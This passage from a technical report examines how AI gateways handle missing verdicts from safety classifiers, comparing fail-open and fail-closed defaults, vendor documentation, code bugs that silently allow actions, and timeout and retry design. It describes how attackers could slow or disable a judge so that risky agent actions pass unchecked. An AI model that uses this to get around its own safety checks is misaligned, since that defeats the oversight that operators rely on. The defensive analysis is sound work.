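The API rows are the most relevant, because a gateway would normally reach a hosted judge through an API, the interface that lets programs use a model. The 99.9% availability assumed earlier for the bank's judge lies between the two recent API figures. Those figures are for general-purpose models, and a small classifier that the bank runs itself could be more or less reliable. The older averages cover periods that began between 2021 and 2023, so the table doesn't show a steady trend for any one service.

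Availability figures can understate the risk of missing verdicts. Chu and colleagues followed OpenAI's practice of counting a minute of partial outage as 0.3 minutes, which reduced the 1,675 minutes of partial outage in their data for Anthropic's API to 502. Counting those minutes in full would lower the API's availability from 99.92% to about 99.72%. An average user may notice nothing during a partial outage, but an attacker who can retry needs only some of the safety checks to fail, so the lower weight makes less sense for a safety check than for an average user.

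Incidents in the data peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time, and those at OpenAI and Anthropic were more frequent on weekdays. If most of a product's requests also arrive in those hours, the share of requests without a verdict will be higher than the share of minutes in which the classifier is unavailable. OpenAI's *Errors on API Endpoints* (2025) also warns that its availability figures combine all models and customer tiers, so an individual customer's experience may differ. An operator therefore needs to measure missing verdicts at its own gateway.

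Most incidents last long enough for an attacker to notice and use them. Chu and colleagues found that the four services in the table took a median of 46 to 79 minutes to resolve an incident and averaged four to six days between incidents. More than 90% of incidents at each provider ended within ten hours, but 6% to 8% lasted over a day.

Recent incidents fit that range. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) recorded elevated errors for 1 hour and 18 minutes, including on Anthropic's API. IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) recorded problems for 4 hours and 24 minutes. Many requests probably succeeded during both incidents, but if the bank's judge had been down for as long as either one, a one-hour hold on payments would not have covered the outage.

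User reports suggest that disruptions have become more common. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes an analysis of Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services. The analysts counted days on which a service received more than ten times its usual number of reports. Across four large AI apps, the count rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, including 39 for Claude. The count depends on how many people use a service and choose to report problems, so it is a weaker guide to missing verdicts than error logs.

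Outages also differ in how far they spread. Of the 156 incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, 150 affected a single endpoint, the address where the platform offers one deployed model. They consider this effective containment, and for most customers it is. But if the failed endpoint serves the judge, the main model at another endpoint probably still works, and the bank's agent can continue without its check. Whole services at one provider often failed together. On 83% of the days when Claude's chat service had an outage, Anthropic's API had one too.

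### Accidents and attacks

The incident records above mostly describe accidents, or outages whose cause the provider has not published. When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026, OpenAI reported a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure issue and SpaceXAI the failure in Memphis. None of them described an attack, and Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause. Deliberate attacks do happen, though. OpenAI said in November 2023 that traffic resembling a distributed denial-of-service attack, a flood from many machines at once, had caused a series of ChatGPT outages. The traffic kept users out of ChatGPT, but nothing suggests that it was meant to get a request past a safety check.

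There appears to be no public case of an attacker deliberately disabling a classifier to get a request through an AI gateway. The evidence that this can work comes from experiments, such as Zhou and colleagues' mock shop, and from older security products. Zhang (2026), in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, describes the wider problem as an emerging research area.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence that nobody has tried such an attack. Chu and colleagues found that only about 6% of incident reports came with a postmortem, a later account of what went wrong. A status page also probably wouldn't show an attack that delayed one customer's judge for 30 seconds. And if a gateway fails open without recording missing verdicts, its operator can't find the unchecked requests afterwards.

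An operator who does keep such records can look for signs that distinguish an attack from an accidental failure. An expired certificate or a faulty software release usually starts affecting all customers at the same moment. In an attack on capacity, the computation used per check may rise while the number of requests stays flat, and the increase comes from a few accounts or documents. The clearest warning is a risky action that goes through unchecked soon after the same account has sent requests that took an unusual amount of computation to check. Even this isn't proof, since a customer with very long invoices could produce the same pattern by accident. If the operator can't tell which it was, the unchecked action still needs review.

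## What deployed systems do when no verdict arrives

Microsoft and Anthropic document opposite defaults for what some of their products do when a safety check gives no verdict. Microsoft's content filter lets the request through. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, does the same unless the operator changes a setting. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, blocks the action.

The table gives the behaviour each company documented as of the date shown. This documentation describes how a product should behave, but doesn't measure how often checks give no verdict or how the product performs under attack.

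| Product and date | What the service checks | Time limit | Default with no verdict | Can the operator change it? | Record of the missing verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure content filter, April 2026 | Prompts and outputs | Not given | Allow | No setting described | An error object in the response |
| Copilot Studio with an external detector, September 2025 | The agent's planned tool calls | 1 second | Allow | No setting described | Audit logs of exchanges with the detector |
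| Copilot Studio with an external detector, February 2026 | Each tool call | 1 second | Allow | Yes, to block | Not specified |
| Claude Code's auto mode, October 2026 | Tool calls that fixed rules don't settle | Not given | Block | No setting described, but a rule can exempt chosen commands | A message on screen, but no entry in the list of recent denials |

### Azure's content filter

According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter for models that the company sells through Azure is down or too slow, the request completes without it. The response has status code 200, which normally means success, and contains an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises customers to check for this object.

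The error object matters because the rest of the response looks normal. The `finish_reason` field records why the model stopped writing: `stop` for a natural end, `length` for a length limit, or `content_filter` if the filter intervened.

| Outcome | Status code | `finish_reason` | Other sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter blocked the prompt | 400 | None | An error with the code `content_filter` |
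| The filter blocked the output | 200 | `content_filter` | Usually no text |
| The filter passed the output | 200 | `stop` or `length` | No error object |
| The filter did not run on the output | 200 | `stop` or `length` | An error object with the code `content_filter_error` |

A program that checks only the status code and `finish_reason` can't distinguish output that passed the filter from output the filter never checked.

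Microsoft describes no setting to make the filter fail closed, but customers can add this policy themselves because the response reaches their own program first. If the bank's program finds the error object, it can withhold the text or block the model's proposed tool call. This is harder in streaming mode, where the program would have to hold each segment until it could determine whether the filter had checked it.

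### Copilot Studio's one-second limit

Copilot Studio lets an organisation connect an external threat detector that reviews tool calls before the agent runs them. The detector can be Microsoft Defender, another company's product or one the organisation built itself. When Microsoft announced the feature in September 2025, it gave the detector one second to respond. If no response arrived in time, the agent "assumes approval and continues". The announcement mentioned no way to change this.

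By February 2026, Microsoft's setup instructions included an option called "Set error behavior" for when the detector replies late or returns an error. The default is "Allow the agent to respond", and the alternative is "Block the query". The default also lets the agent run the unchecked tool, though an administrator could read the label as covering only chat replies. Pangea's *Copilot Studio*, a setup guide for a CrowdStrike detector, labels the options more clearly as fail-open and fail-closed.

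Some of Microsoft's documentation still describes only the original behaviour. A note in the February instructions says the agent will run the tool if it gets no decision within a second, and doesn't mention the option to block. As of June 2026, Microsoft's guide for detector developers also says a late reply counts as "allow".

These passages probably describe the default, since the setting's description explicitly covers late replies. If they apply to every configuration, "Block the query" would protect against errors but not timeouts, and an attacker can often slow a check down. An operator can check this by connecting a test detector that waits two seconds before answering and seeing whether the tool runs.

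The one-second limit also rules out some detectors. The bank's judge takes 1.5 seconds, so every check would time out, and under the default setting every payment would go through without a verdict. The reasoning guard model in *RealGuard* takes 792 milliseconds, which would leave only about 200 milliseconds for the network and any queue. Copilot Studio can also send the chat history and earlier tool outputs with each check, so an operator should time the detector on long sessions as well as short ones.

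The connection test during setup wouldn't reveal that the detector is too slow on real tool calls. In that test, Copilot Studio sends an empty request to a separate validation address, and the detector can quickly confirm that it is working.

In February 2026 the feature was still in preview, and Microsoft advises against using preview features in production. It covers only agents that use generative orchestration, in which a model chooses the tools. Copilot Studio never calls the detector for its older "classic" agents, so the block setting doesn't protect them.

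### Claude Code's auto mode

According to Anthropic's configuration reference as of October 2026, Claude Code fails closed. It denies an action if it can't read the classifier's reply, or if a separate safety check refuses the classifier's own request. Anthropic's list of error messages includes two other causes of a missing verdict: a temporarily unavailable model and a session transcript too long for the classifier to process.

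If a safeguard blocks a request from another classifier, that classifier returns no verdict, and a gateway that fails open would let the action through. A forced false alarm, which normally only denies service to users, could then become a bypass. Claude Code instead stops the action when the classifier returns no verdict.

Claude Code also limits its classifier's input. It includes the user's messages and the agent's commands but leaves out the commands' output. An attacker who plants text in a file therefore can't lengthen the check directly through that output, although the text may still influence the commands the agent writes.

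A classifier outage doesn't stop all work, because Claude Code applies some fixed rules first. If a developer has permitted one specific test command, it still runs during an outage, and rules that forbid actions still apply. Developers can instead send nearly all shell commands to the classifier, which may catch a dangerous file name or option that a narrow rule would let through, but more of the agent's work then depends on the classifier.

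According to Anthropic, Claude Code falls back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Operators should test whether missing verdicts count towards these limits. If they do, an outage could block the first few actions and then pass decisions to users, who caught far fewer planted commands than the classifier did in Anthropic's own study.

### Failure policies hidden in code

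A gateway's code determines what happens when a check fails, and this may not match its settings or documentation. Programmers often add an error handler to a call so that a failure in another service doesn't crash the program. Suppose the bank has a function that returns "true" when the judge classifies a payment as harmful. If the judge times out, the error handler logs the error and the function returns "false". The rest of the program receives the same value it would for a harmless payment, so it sends the payment.

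The same mistake can occur when a reply arrives without a decision in it. Detectors for Copilot Studio return a field called `blockAction`, which is true or false. Microsoft's example of an error reply contains an error code but no `blockAction`. If the bank's own gateway used this format and treated a missing field as "false", it would allow the action whenever it received such an error. A program that blocks only when it finds the word "unsafe" in a judge's written answer has the same flaw, because the answer may be cut off before that word appears.

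Some classifiers return a score instead of a word. Suppose the bank blocks any payment with a risk score above 0.8, and its program sets the score to 0 before it calls the classifier. If no answer arrives, the score stays at 0 and the payment goes through. If the score measured safety and the bank blocked low values, the same default would block the payment. A reviewer has to know whether a high score means risk or safety before judging whether a default is safe.

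A failed calculation can also produce a special value called NaN ("not a number"). In standard computer arithmetic, checking whether NaN is greater or less than a number always returns "false". If the score is NaN, the rule "block if the score is above 0.8" would let the payment through, while "allow only if the score is at most 0.8" would block it, even though the two rules are equivalent for ordinary numbers.

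Empty results are harder to handle. *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error* (henry_coding101, 2025), a post on Microsoft's community forum, describes a blocklist that included a Cantonese term for self-harm and worked on prompts but not on outputs. In the Azure response quoted in the post, the `content_filter_result` field held the error object, while the almost identically named `content_filter_results` was empty.

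An empty list of filter results passes a check that no category was flagged and a check that every category is safe, because it contains nothing unsafe. Both checks seem sensible, but the program also has to confirm that it received a result for each category it expects. However, Microsoft's example of an output that passes has no category results, so an operator should check what their own version returns before adding this rule.

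Microsoft's documentation put the error object in the singular field in November 2025 but in the plural field in April 2026. A program that followed the April version would find no error in the response in the forum post and would treat the output as checked. Looking in both fields avoids this. The post is one user's report from January 2025, so it doesn't show how common the problem is or whether Azure still returns responses in that form.

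A failure policy can also be hidden inside another company's service. An external detector may call its own model, which can also fail. If the detector's developers chose to return `blockAction: false` in that case, Copilot Studio would receive a valid "allow" on time. The operator's "Block the query" setting, which applies when no verdict arrives, would then have no effect. An operator therefore needs to ask the supplier what the detector returns when its model is unavailable. A supplier could report such failures in the optional diagnostics field of Microsoft's format.

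### Telling "checked and safe" from "not checked"

A request that raises no warning may not have been checked. A gateway should record whether each action went ahead and one of four results for every check: allow, block, no verdict or not required. An operator can then find unchecked requests by searching for actions that went ahead with "no verdict".

The gateway needs to record each check separately, because one request can have several checks. In the response that henry_coding101 posted, Azure had checked the prompt and listed a result for each category, but had not checked the output. A single "filter ran" entry for the whole request would have hidden the missing output check.

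"Not required" needs its own label because a result may be missing due to configuration rather than an outage. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview*, as of June 2026, describes a newer system that can check user input, tool calls, tool responses and final output. The two tool checks are in preview, and each runs only if the operator has configured it. An agent's own guardrail completely replaces the guardrail on its underlying model, so an operator who adds a custom guardrail to an agent and leaves out one of the model's checks loses that check, even though every classifier is working.

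In Claude Code, the message below a blocked tool call shows why it was blocked. "Denied by auto mode classifier" means the classifier judged the call unsafe. "Not run · auto mode's check had no usable answer" means Claude Code blocked the call without a verdict. The "Recently denied" list omits calls blocked without a verdict, so an empty list doesn't show that the classifier has been working. A team that wants to measure outages has to count the "Not run" messages separately. Developers can also run their own program whenever the classifier denies an action, but they would need to test whether it runs when there is no verdict.

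Microsoft said in its announcement that Copilot Studio keeps detailed audit logs of every interaction with an external detector. An operator should check that a timeout looks different from an approval in those logs. The operator can also compare the logs with the detector's own records. If agents ran 10,000 tool calls in a day and the detector approved only 9,970, at least 30 calls ran without approval.

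Matching totals don't prove that every check worked, because the two systems measure time at different places. If the detector sends its reply after 0.95 seconds, the reply may reach the agent after the one-second deadline. The detector's log then contains a verdict that the agent never used. The clearest evidence is a "block" in the detector's log for a tool call that ran anyway. Copilot Studio can send identifiers for the conversation and the step in the agent's plan, so an operator can match the two sets of records call by call.

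Operators can also test the classifier by sending a request it should always block. Palo Alto Networks' *Configure SaaS Agent Security as an External Threat Detection System* describes a harmless test prompt for its Copilot Studio detector. If the gateway fails open and the test prompt gets through, either the detector gave no verdict or something is wrong with its connection or rules. If the gateway fails closed, an outage will also block the test prompt, so the operator has to check the detector's log for a verdict.

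Test prompts detect complete outages much faster than partial ones. A prompt sent every minute would reveal a complete outage at the next attempt. If 1 check in 1,000 gives no verdict, and the failures are independent, test prompts would take 1,000 minutes on average, or nearly 17 hours, to encounter a failure. Even then, the result would not identify which customers' requests had gone unchecked, so the operator would still need a record of every check.

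## The arguments for letting requests through and for blocking them

Microsoft and Anthropic chose opposite defaults, and both are defensible. Which policy does more harm depends largely on who is sending requests while the check is down.

### The case for letting requests through

Most people who ask the bank's agent to send money want to pay their own bills. Suppose 1 payment in 10,000 is fraudulent. If the judge crashes by accident and the gateway blocks every payment, it stops 9,999 honest payments for each fraudulent one. Some customers may miss a rent deadline. Interruptions to other products can do more harm. For example, a security team that uses an agent to investigate a break-in can't easily wait until the classifier recovers.

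A fail-closed policy also adds the classifier's downtime to the product's. Suppose a payment needs the gateway, the main model and the judge, and each is available 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are available 0.999³ ≈ 99.7% of the time. The bank loses about 130 minutes of payments in a 30-day month, compared with 43 minutes for a single component. If the judge fails open, payments need only the gateway and the main model, and the bank loses 86 minutes. At 99.5% availability per component, roughly what Anthropic's API achieved in the summer of 2026, a chain of three would be down for nearly 11 hours a month.

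When components fail together, as services at one provider often do, blocking adds less downtime than these figures suggest. If the main model is down, the agent proposes no payments, so the gateway has nothing to block or let through. If all three components always failed at the same time, the bank would lose 43 minutes of service under either policy.

An unchecked payment may also still face other controls, such as the bank's phone confirmation for new payees.

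Blocking could reduce safety in the long run, because people may turn off a safeguard that often stops their work. A fail-open gateway whose judge is down 0.1% of the time leaves about 0.1% of payments unchecked. If customers responded to a fail-closed policy by moving more than 0.1% of their payments to a route with no check, more payments would go unchecked. There seem to be no public figures on how often users of AI gateways switch to unchecked routes. The comparison also leaves out that attackers can time their attempts for when a fail-open gateway's judge is down.

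A blocked request can also come from someone trying to repair the system. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, had two large outages in late 2025. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's security systems slowed both repairs by keeping staff from the tools they needed. In the first outage, many customers couldn't log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a bot check that had also failed.

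Cloudflare has since built backup ways for staff to get authorized for 18 key services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in April 2026. An emergency route like this makes a fail-closed policy easier to tolerate. It is also a bypass, so the operator has to restrict who can use it and record each use.

### The case for blocking

Computer security has had a principle for this choice since the 1960s, known as fail-safe defaults. A system should deny access unless it has a reason to grant it.

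One argument for the principle is that mistakes are easier to discover in a program that blocks by default. Such a mistake will probably turn away someone who should get in, and that person will complain, while a mistake in a program that allows by default will probably let in someone it should have kept out, and nobody may notice. Similarly, when a classifier outage hits a fail-closed gateway, the bank's support line gets calls within minutes, but with a fail-open gateway the bank may find out weeks later from fraud reports.

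The principle is a warning, not an absolute rule. An engineer can depart from it after careful review, but should be able to explain why doing so is acceptable.

MITRE, a US nonprofit, lists failing open in its public catalogue of software weaknesses. The entry, *CWE-636*, covers any design that responds to an error by falling back to a state less secure than other available options. MITRE attributes the weakness mainly to a wish to "fail functional", which means keeping the product running to save on administration and support. It warns that this can give administrators a false sense of security.

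One of MITRE's examples closely resembles an attack on a classifier's capacity. A network switch uses a table of addresses to send each message only to its intended recipient. If an attacker fills the table with false entries, some switches start sending messages to every connected machine, including the attacker's. The attacker gets around the restriction by using up the resource it depends on. MITRE suggests limiting how many entries each connection can add, so that the other connections keep working normally.

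GCVE's *CWE-636*, a page in a public vulnerability database, links 129 reported vulnerabilities to this weakness. One record from June 2026, a duplicate of another advisory, concerns OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent whose connection to the chat program Mattermost could fail open when the channel type was missing. The count may understate the problem, since MITRE noted in 2008 that people rarely report design flaws publicly because such flaws are hard to fix.

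OWASP added a category called "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" to the 2025 edition of its top ten risks for web applications, which is separate from its list for language models. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released*, a trade-press summary, cites the example of systems that fail open when they should deny access, and includes the advice to design systems that fail closed.

That doesn't make every crash acceptable. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* lists 24 weaknesses, including both failing open and uncaught errors that can crash a whole program. So a gateway that stops all work because one classifier sent an unreadable reply also has a fault to repair.

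Blocking is harder when a task has several steps. Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025), a training company's summary of the category, explains that failing closed on a transaction means rolling back all of it. Suppose the bank's agent adds a new payee and the judge then times out on the payment. If the gateway blocks only the payment, the new payee stays on the account, where a later payment attempt could use it.

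### Comparing the two costs

Both policies can be expensive in the same system. Zhou and colleagues found that under induced delay, a default of allow let actions through unreviewed and a default of block stopped legitimate work. An operator can choose between them by estimating three quantities for a request that has no verdict:

- *h* is the chance that the request is harmful.
- *L* is the expected loss from letting a harmful request through.
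- *C* is the cost of blocking a harmless one.

If a request is harmful with probability *h*, letting it through does expected damage *hL*, where *L* is the damage from a harmful request that gets through. Blocking it does expected damage (1 − *h*)*C*, where *C* is the damage from blocking a harmless request. Blocking does less expected damage when *hL* > (1 − *h*)*C*, or equivalently when *L*/*C* > (1 − *h*)/*h*.

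| Chance that the request is harmful (*h*) | Blocking is cheaper if *L* is more than |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 9,999 times *C* |
| 0.1% | 999 times *C* |
| 1% | 99 times *C* |
| 5% | 19 times *C* |
| 50% | *C* |

Suppose a fraudulent £240 payment costs the bank £300, including staff time, and blocking an honest one costs £2 in support calls and lost goodwill. *L* is then 150 times *C*. If 1 payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, letting a payment through costs 3p on average and blocking it costs almost £2, so the bank should let it through. The two policies cost the same when *h* = *C*/(*L* + *C*), which is about 0.66%, or 1 fraudulent payment in 151.

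Other controls can reduce *L*. If phone confirmation stops nine out of ten fraudulent payments during the outage, the expected loss from letting one past the gateway falls to roughly a tenth. A control that depends on the same unavailable judge doesn't reduce *L*.

*C* depends on how the bank blocks a payment. Holding a payment until the judge recovers usually costs less than rejecting it, and a ten-minute delay costs less than a day-long one. If the bank can reduce *C* from £2 to 20p by holding payments and telling customers why, the break-even rate drops from 1 fraudulent payment in 151 to 1 in 1,501.

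The rule compares averages, so it suits losses that a bank can absorb many times over. It is less useful for a request that might help someone build a biological weapon, because nobody can estimate *L* confidently. A rough estimate is still sometimes enough. If *L* is at least a billion times *C*, blocking has the lower average loss as long as at least about 1 in a billion of the requests without a verdict are harmful.

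### How an attacker changes the calculation

The share of all requests that are harmful is the wrong value for *h* when someone can cause the missing verdicts, although it is the easiest to find.

Suppose the bank handles a million payments a month, 0.01% of them are fraudulent, and the judge times out at random on 0.1%. Of the 1,000 payments without a verdict, only 0.1 would be fraudulent on average. Now suppose an attacker submits 50 more fraudulent payments, each with a document that reliably makes the judge time out. Fraud rises from 0.010% to 0.015% of all payments, but from 0.01% to nearly 5% of those without a verdict. With *L* at 150 times *C*, the bank should now block payments without a verdict.

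The surrounding traffic can help the bank estimate *h*. If the judge is answering everything else normally, a timeout on one payment is more suspicious than one during a general outage. A payment that times out during a general outage may still be malicious, because an attacker may have caused the outage or waited for one.

Operators can misread the cause of an outage while it is happening. During the first outage, Cloudflare (2025) initially suspected a very large denial-of-service attack, because its systems kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error, and its status page, hosted by another company, went down at the same time. The status page failure was a coincidence, and a change to database permissions had caused the outage. An operator could also mistake an attack for an accident, so it is risky to wait for a diagnosis before choosing the failure policy.

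The bank can instead compare the two policies over a whole outage. Suppose the judge is down for 43 minutes and customers try to send 4,300 payments in that time, with fraud at its everyday rate. In the second row of the table, an attacker sends another 230 fraudulent payments.

| Outage | Cost if the gateway fails open | Cost if it fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Accident that nobody exploits | About £130 | About £8,600 |
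| Attacker sends 230 fraudulent payments | About £69,000 | About £8,600 |

With these invented figures, failing open is cheaper over time only if attackers exploit fewer than about one in eight outages. A bank that has never seen such an attack might find this threshold reassuring.

But the bank can't treat the frequency of attacks as fixed, because it depends partly on the failure policy. With a fail-open policy, a fraudster who disables the judge can get money out. With a fail-closed policy, the same attack causes only an outage, which is of little use to a fraudster but may still appeal to someone who wants to disrupt the bank or extort money from it.

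The policies also differ in their worst cases. The number of honest customers limits the harm from failing closed, and the bank knows roughly how many it has. The loss from failing open depends on how many fraudulent payments the attacker has ready. If the attacker had 2,300 ready instead of 230, the loss would be about £690,000, unless some other control capped the total.

### Browsers and revoked certificates

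Web browsers had this problem long before AI gateways did. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which the company that issued it can revoke if someone steals the website's secret key. A browser can check with the issuer's server whether a certificate is still valid, but for years major browsers accepted the certificate if no answer arrived.

Browsers had good reasons to connect even when they couldn't check whether a site's certificate had been revoked. If they had refused, an outage at one issuer could have cut people off from every site that used its certificates. Wi-Fi networks in hotels and airports also often blocked the check until the user had logged in, and the login page itself might have a certificate that needed checking.

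However, an attacker usually has to intercept the victim's connection to impersonate a website with a stolen certificate, and anyone who can do that can probably also block the query to the issuer. The check therefore failed against the attackers it was meant to stop, even though it worked in ordinary use. Almost all failed queries were harmless, so *h* was tiny in ordinary use, but it was close to 1 for a victim whose connection an attacker controlled.

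Neither failure policy solved this well. Some browser makers later began sending browsers lists of revoked certificates in advance, so that they could check a certificate without contacting a third party when connecting.

### Google Cloud's quota check

On 12 June 2025, a fault in Service Control, a program that reads the quotas and policies for customers' requests, disrupted Google Cloud around the world. In an incident report that Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reproduced on its status page, Google traced the outage to a quota feature it had added on 29 May without proper error handling. According to the report, as quoted by Willison (2025), a policy change with blank fields then spread to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly.

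Google recovered by bypassing the quota check, according to its preliminary statement (copied in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*). Most regions were working again within two hours. In its later report, reproduced by Ventrata, Google said it would redesign Service Control to fail open, which would make a similar bypass automatic.

The decision rule supports this remedy for quotas because *L* is small and *C* is very large. If the quota check is unavailable for a few hours, some customers may use more computing than they should, but blocking every request stops the work of businesses that have done nothing wrong.

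The argument doesn't apply to everything a policy service might check. If the missing policy controlled who could read a company's data, letting requests through could permanently expose that data. Even a quota can be a safety control. For example, the bank limits blocked payment attempts, and an attacker would benefit if that limit disappeared while the judge was down.

### Cloudflare's bot scores

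The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025 involved a component much like a classifier service. Cloudflare's Bot Management uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to have come from a bot rather than a person. Website owners can use the score in their own rules, for example to block likely bots.

The faulty database change doubled the size of a file that lists the features the model uses. The software could handle 200 features and normally used about 60, but the new file had more than 200. Cloudflare was moving customers between two versions of its proxy, the program that handles their traffic, and Cloudflare reported that the versions responded differently:

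| | New proxy | Old proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the bad file | Returned server errors | Gave every request a bot score of zero |
| Website with a rule against bots | Visitors saw an error page | The rule blocked many real visitors |
| Website that didn't use bot scores in its rules | Errors on any traffic that depended on the bot module | No effect |

The new proxy in effect failed closed, because an unhandled error stopped the traffic. In the old proxy, the failure policy depended on rules that customers had written for a different purpose. A rule that blocked low scores treated requests with a score of zero as bots. A separate "no score" value would have let each customer decide what should happen when scoring failed.

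Other Cloudflare products failed differently during the same incident. Access, which controls who can log in to companies' applications, showed most users an error page, and nobody whose login failed reached the application. People who had already logged in could keep working. The email filter lost one of its sources of data on senders' reputations and kept delivering mail with less accurate spam detection, though Cloudflare observed no critical effect on customers. These outcomes fit the decision rule fairly well, since an intruder in a company's internal systems can do far more damage than some extra spam.

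Cloudflare's second outage, on 5 December 2025, lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of its web traffic. Engineers had switched off an internal tool for testing firewall rules, which triggered an old programming error. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, so blocking that traffic because of the error protected nobody. Cloudflare (2025) said the "hard-fail logic" in its systems had been "incorrectly applied". It promised that software with a corrupt configuration file would return to a known-good state or pass traffic without scoring it, and said some services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed.

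But letting all traffic past the firewall would have been risky that day, because Cloudflare was strengthening its protection against a critical flaw in React, widely used software for building websites. With no filtering for 25 minutes, websites would have stayed online, but attackers could have reached any that hadn't yet installed the fix. Skipping only the test rules and still applying the real ones would have been better.

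By May 2026, Cloudflare had adopted a more selective approach. Its systems first try to keep using the last configuration that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". Otherwise, they fail open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. Bot Management, for example, would now fail open. An AI gateway can use the same approach for a faulty classifier update, but an old configuration doesn't help when the classifier is overloaded, because each new request still needs its own verdict.

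Google and Cloudflare both moved towards failing open after accidental outages that many people noticed. Their decisions are good evidence that blocking every request is too disruptive when a check prevents little harm. They are weaker evidence about what to do during an attack, because nobody was trying to exploit these failures. Companies probably learn more from outages than from bypasses, because bypasses may go unnoticed.

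### When the policy can differ by action

Much of the dilemma comes from applying one policy to every request. If the bank can choose a policy for each action, it can hold payments while the judge is down and still let the agent draft messages, because *L* is large for a payment to a stranger but small for a draft. The bank can do this without knowing whether the outage is an accident or an attack.

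The choice remains difficult for actions that are both urgent and dangerous. Someone stranded abroad may need money sent to a new account within the hour, and a fraudster posing as that person would make the same request. Both *L* and *C* are high, and the bank can't tell the two apart without the kind of judgement the missing check would have provided. Faster human review might help, but only if enough staff are available during the outage.

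Varying the policy is also harder for text than for tools. A fixed rule can recognise a £240 payment from the tool's name and the amount, without a classifier. To tell whether a chat prompt is a request for a recipe or for help with an attack, the gateway needs the classifier that has just failed. A chat product can still use cruder information, such as whether the account belongs to a vetted customer, but it will block more harmless requests or let through more harmful ones than an agent with a short list of tools.

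The bank also has to consider what a seemingly minor action makes possible. If account lookups stay open during an outage, a fraudster could read a customer's recent payments and mention them on the phone to sound convincing. The resulting theft wouldn't pass through the gateway, so the bank would need to include it in *L* when deciding whether to allow lookups without a verdict.

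## Timeouts, retries and protected capacity

Whichever failure policy the bank chooses for an action, it will need that policy less often if fewer checks end without a verdict. That number depends partly on the gateway's timeout and retry settings. If the timeout is too short, the gateway discards verdicts that were about to arrive, and careless retries can turn a brief slowdown into a long outage.

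### Choosing a timeout

The Amazon Builders' Library article *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes how Amazon's engineers usually choose a timeout. They decide what share of healthy responses they are willing to cut off for being slow, such as 0.1%, and set the timeout to the response time that only that share exceeds. If 1 check in 1,000 takes longer than 300 milliseconds, the timeout is 300 milliseconds.

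This rule cuts off 1 check in 1,000, so a gateway that checks ten million requests a day would leave 10,000 of them without a verdict each day, even when it isn't under attack. Cutting off only 1 in 100,000 would reduce the number to 100. But the timeout might then have to be several seconds, and it would be hard to set accurately because a million measured checks would include only ten that slow.

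The measurements should come from the gateway, so that they include the network and any queue. One Amazon system had a 20-millisecond timeout that worked well except just after software releases, because the timer also covered opening a secure connection, which took longer than 20 milliseconds on a new server. The engineers fixed this by opening connections before the server received traffic. Fast refusals can also distort the measurements. Yanacek, in *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, warns that a service refusing 60% of its traffic can report an excellent median response time while the requests it accepts are very slow.

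A short timeout affects some customers more than others. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* notes that it can make requests that need more processing fail every time. Many of the 10,000 missing verdicts might therefore be for the same few customers with long documents.

A very long timeout can use up the gateway's capacity, because each waiting request occupies part of it. In Google's example, a front end has 1,000 worker threads, each handling one request at a time. It receives 1,000 requests a second and finishes each in 0.1 seconds, so about 100 threads are busy. Then 5% of requests stop completing. With a 100-second timeout, those stalled requests alone need 5,000 threads, and about 80% of all requests fail. Shortening the timeout to one second would reduce the number of threads needed for stalled requests to 50.

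### One deadline for the whole check

If a gateway retries, it needs a deadline for the whole check as well as a timeout for each attempt. Suppose the bank allows 800 milliseconds for checking a prompt:

| Part of the check | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| First attempt | 300 ms |
| Random delay before the retry | Up to 50 ms |
| Retry | 300 ms |
| Remaining work, such as reading the reply, recording the result and applying the failure policy | 150 ms |

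If 0.1% of attempts time out independently, a request and its one retry both time out in 1 case in a million. At 10 million requests a day, that is ten failures instead of 10,000. The gain is smaller if timeouts cluster on long documents. An operator can check for this by recording how often a retry after a timeout succeeds.

The bank's judge needs a different time budget because it typically takes 1.5 seconds. A two-second deadline leaves no time for a second full attempt, so the gateway can retry only if the first attempt fails almost immediately, for example because the judge refused the connection.

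Each service involved in a check should receive the time remaining before the deadline. Google passes this from server to server. If the first server sets a 30-second deadline and works for seven seconds, the next server gets 23. If the second server started its own 30-second clock instead, it could keep working for up to seven seconds after the first had timed out.

When the 800 milliseconds run out, the gateway simply has no verdict, and none of these settings determines whether the request is safe.

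The gateway should retry only the check, not the action being checked, because repeating a payment after a timeout could send the money twice. It should retry only when it has no verdict. A judge can answer the same question differently on different runs, so retrying after a block would give an attacker another chance to get the request allowed.

### How retries multiply

Suppose the bank's agent software calls the gateway, the gateway calls the classifier service's front end, and the front end calls the machine that runs the model. If each of the three callers tries up to three times, one request can cause 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls to the model. In Amazon's example, five layers with three tries each multiply the load by 243.

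A team can layer retries without planning to. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the company's software libraries retry failed requests by default, so a team that adds its own retry loop around one has two layers of retries. The team should check the retry defaults of everything between the agent and the classifier.

The usual fix is to retry at only one layer. In Google's *Handling Overload*, the layer directly above the overloaded service makes up to three attempts, then returns an error that means "overloaded; don't retry". Higher layers pass that error up.

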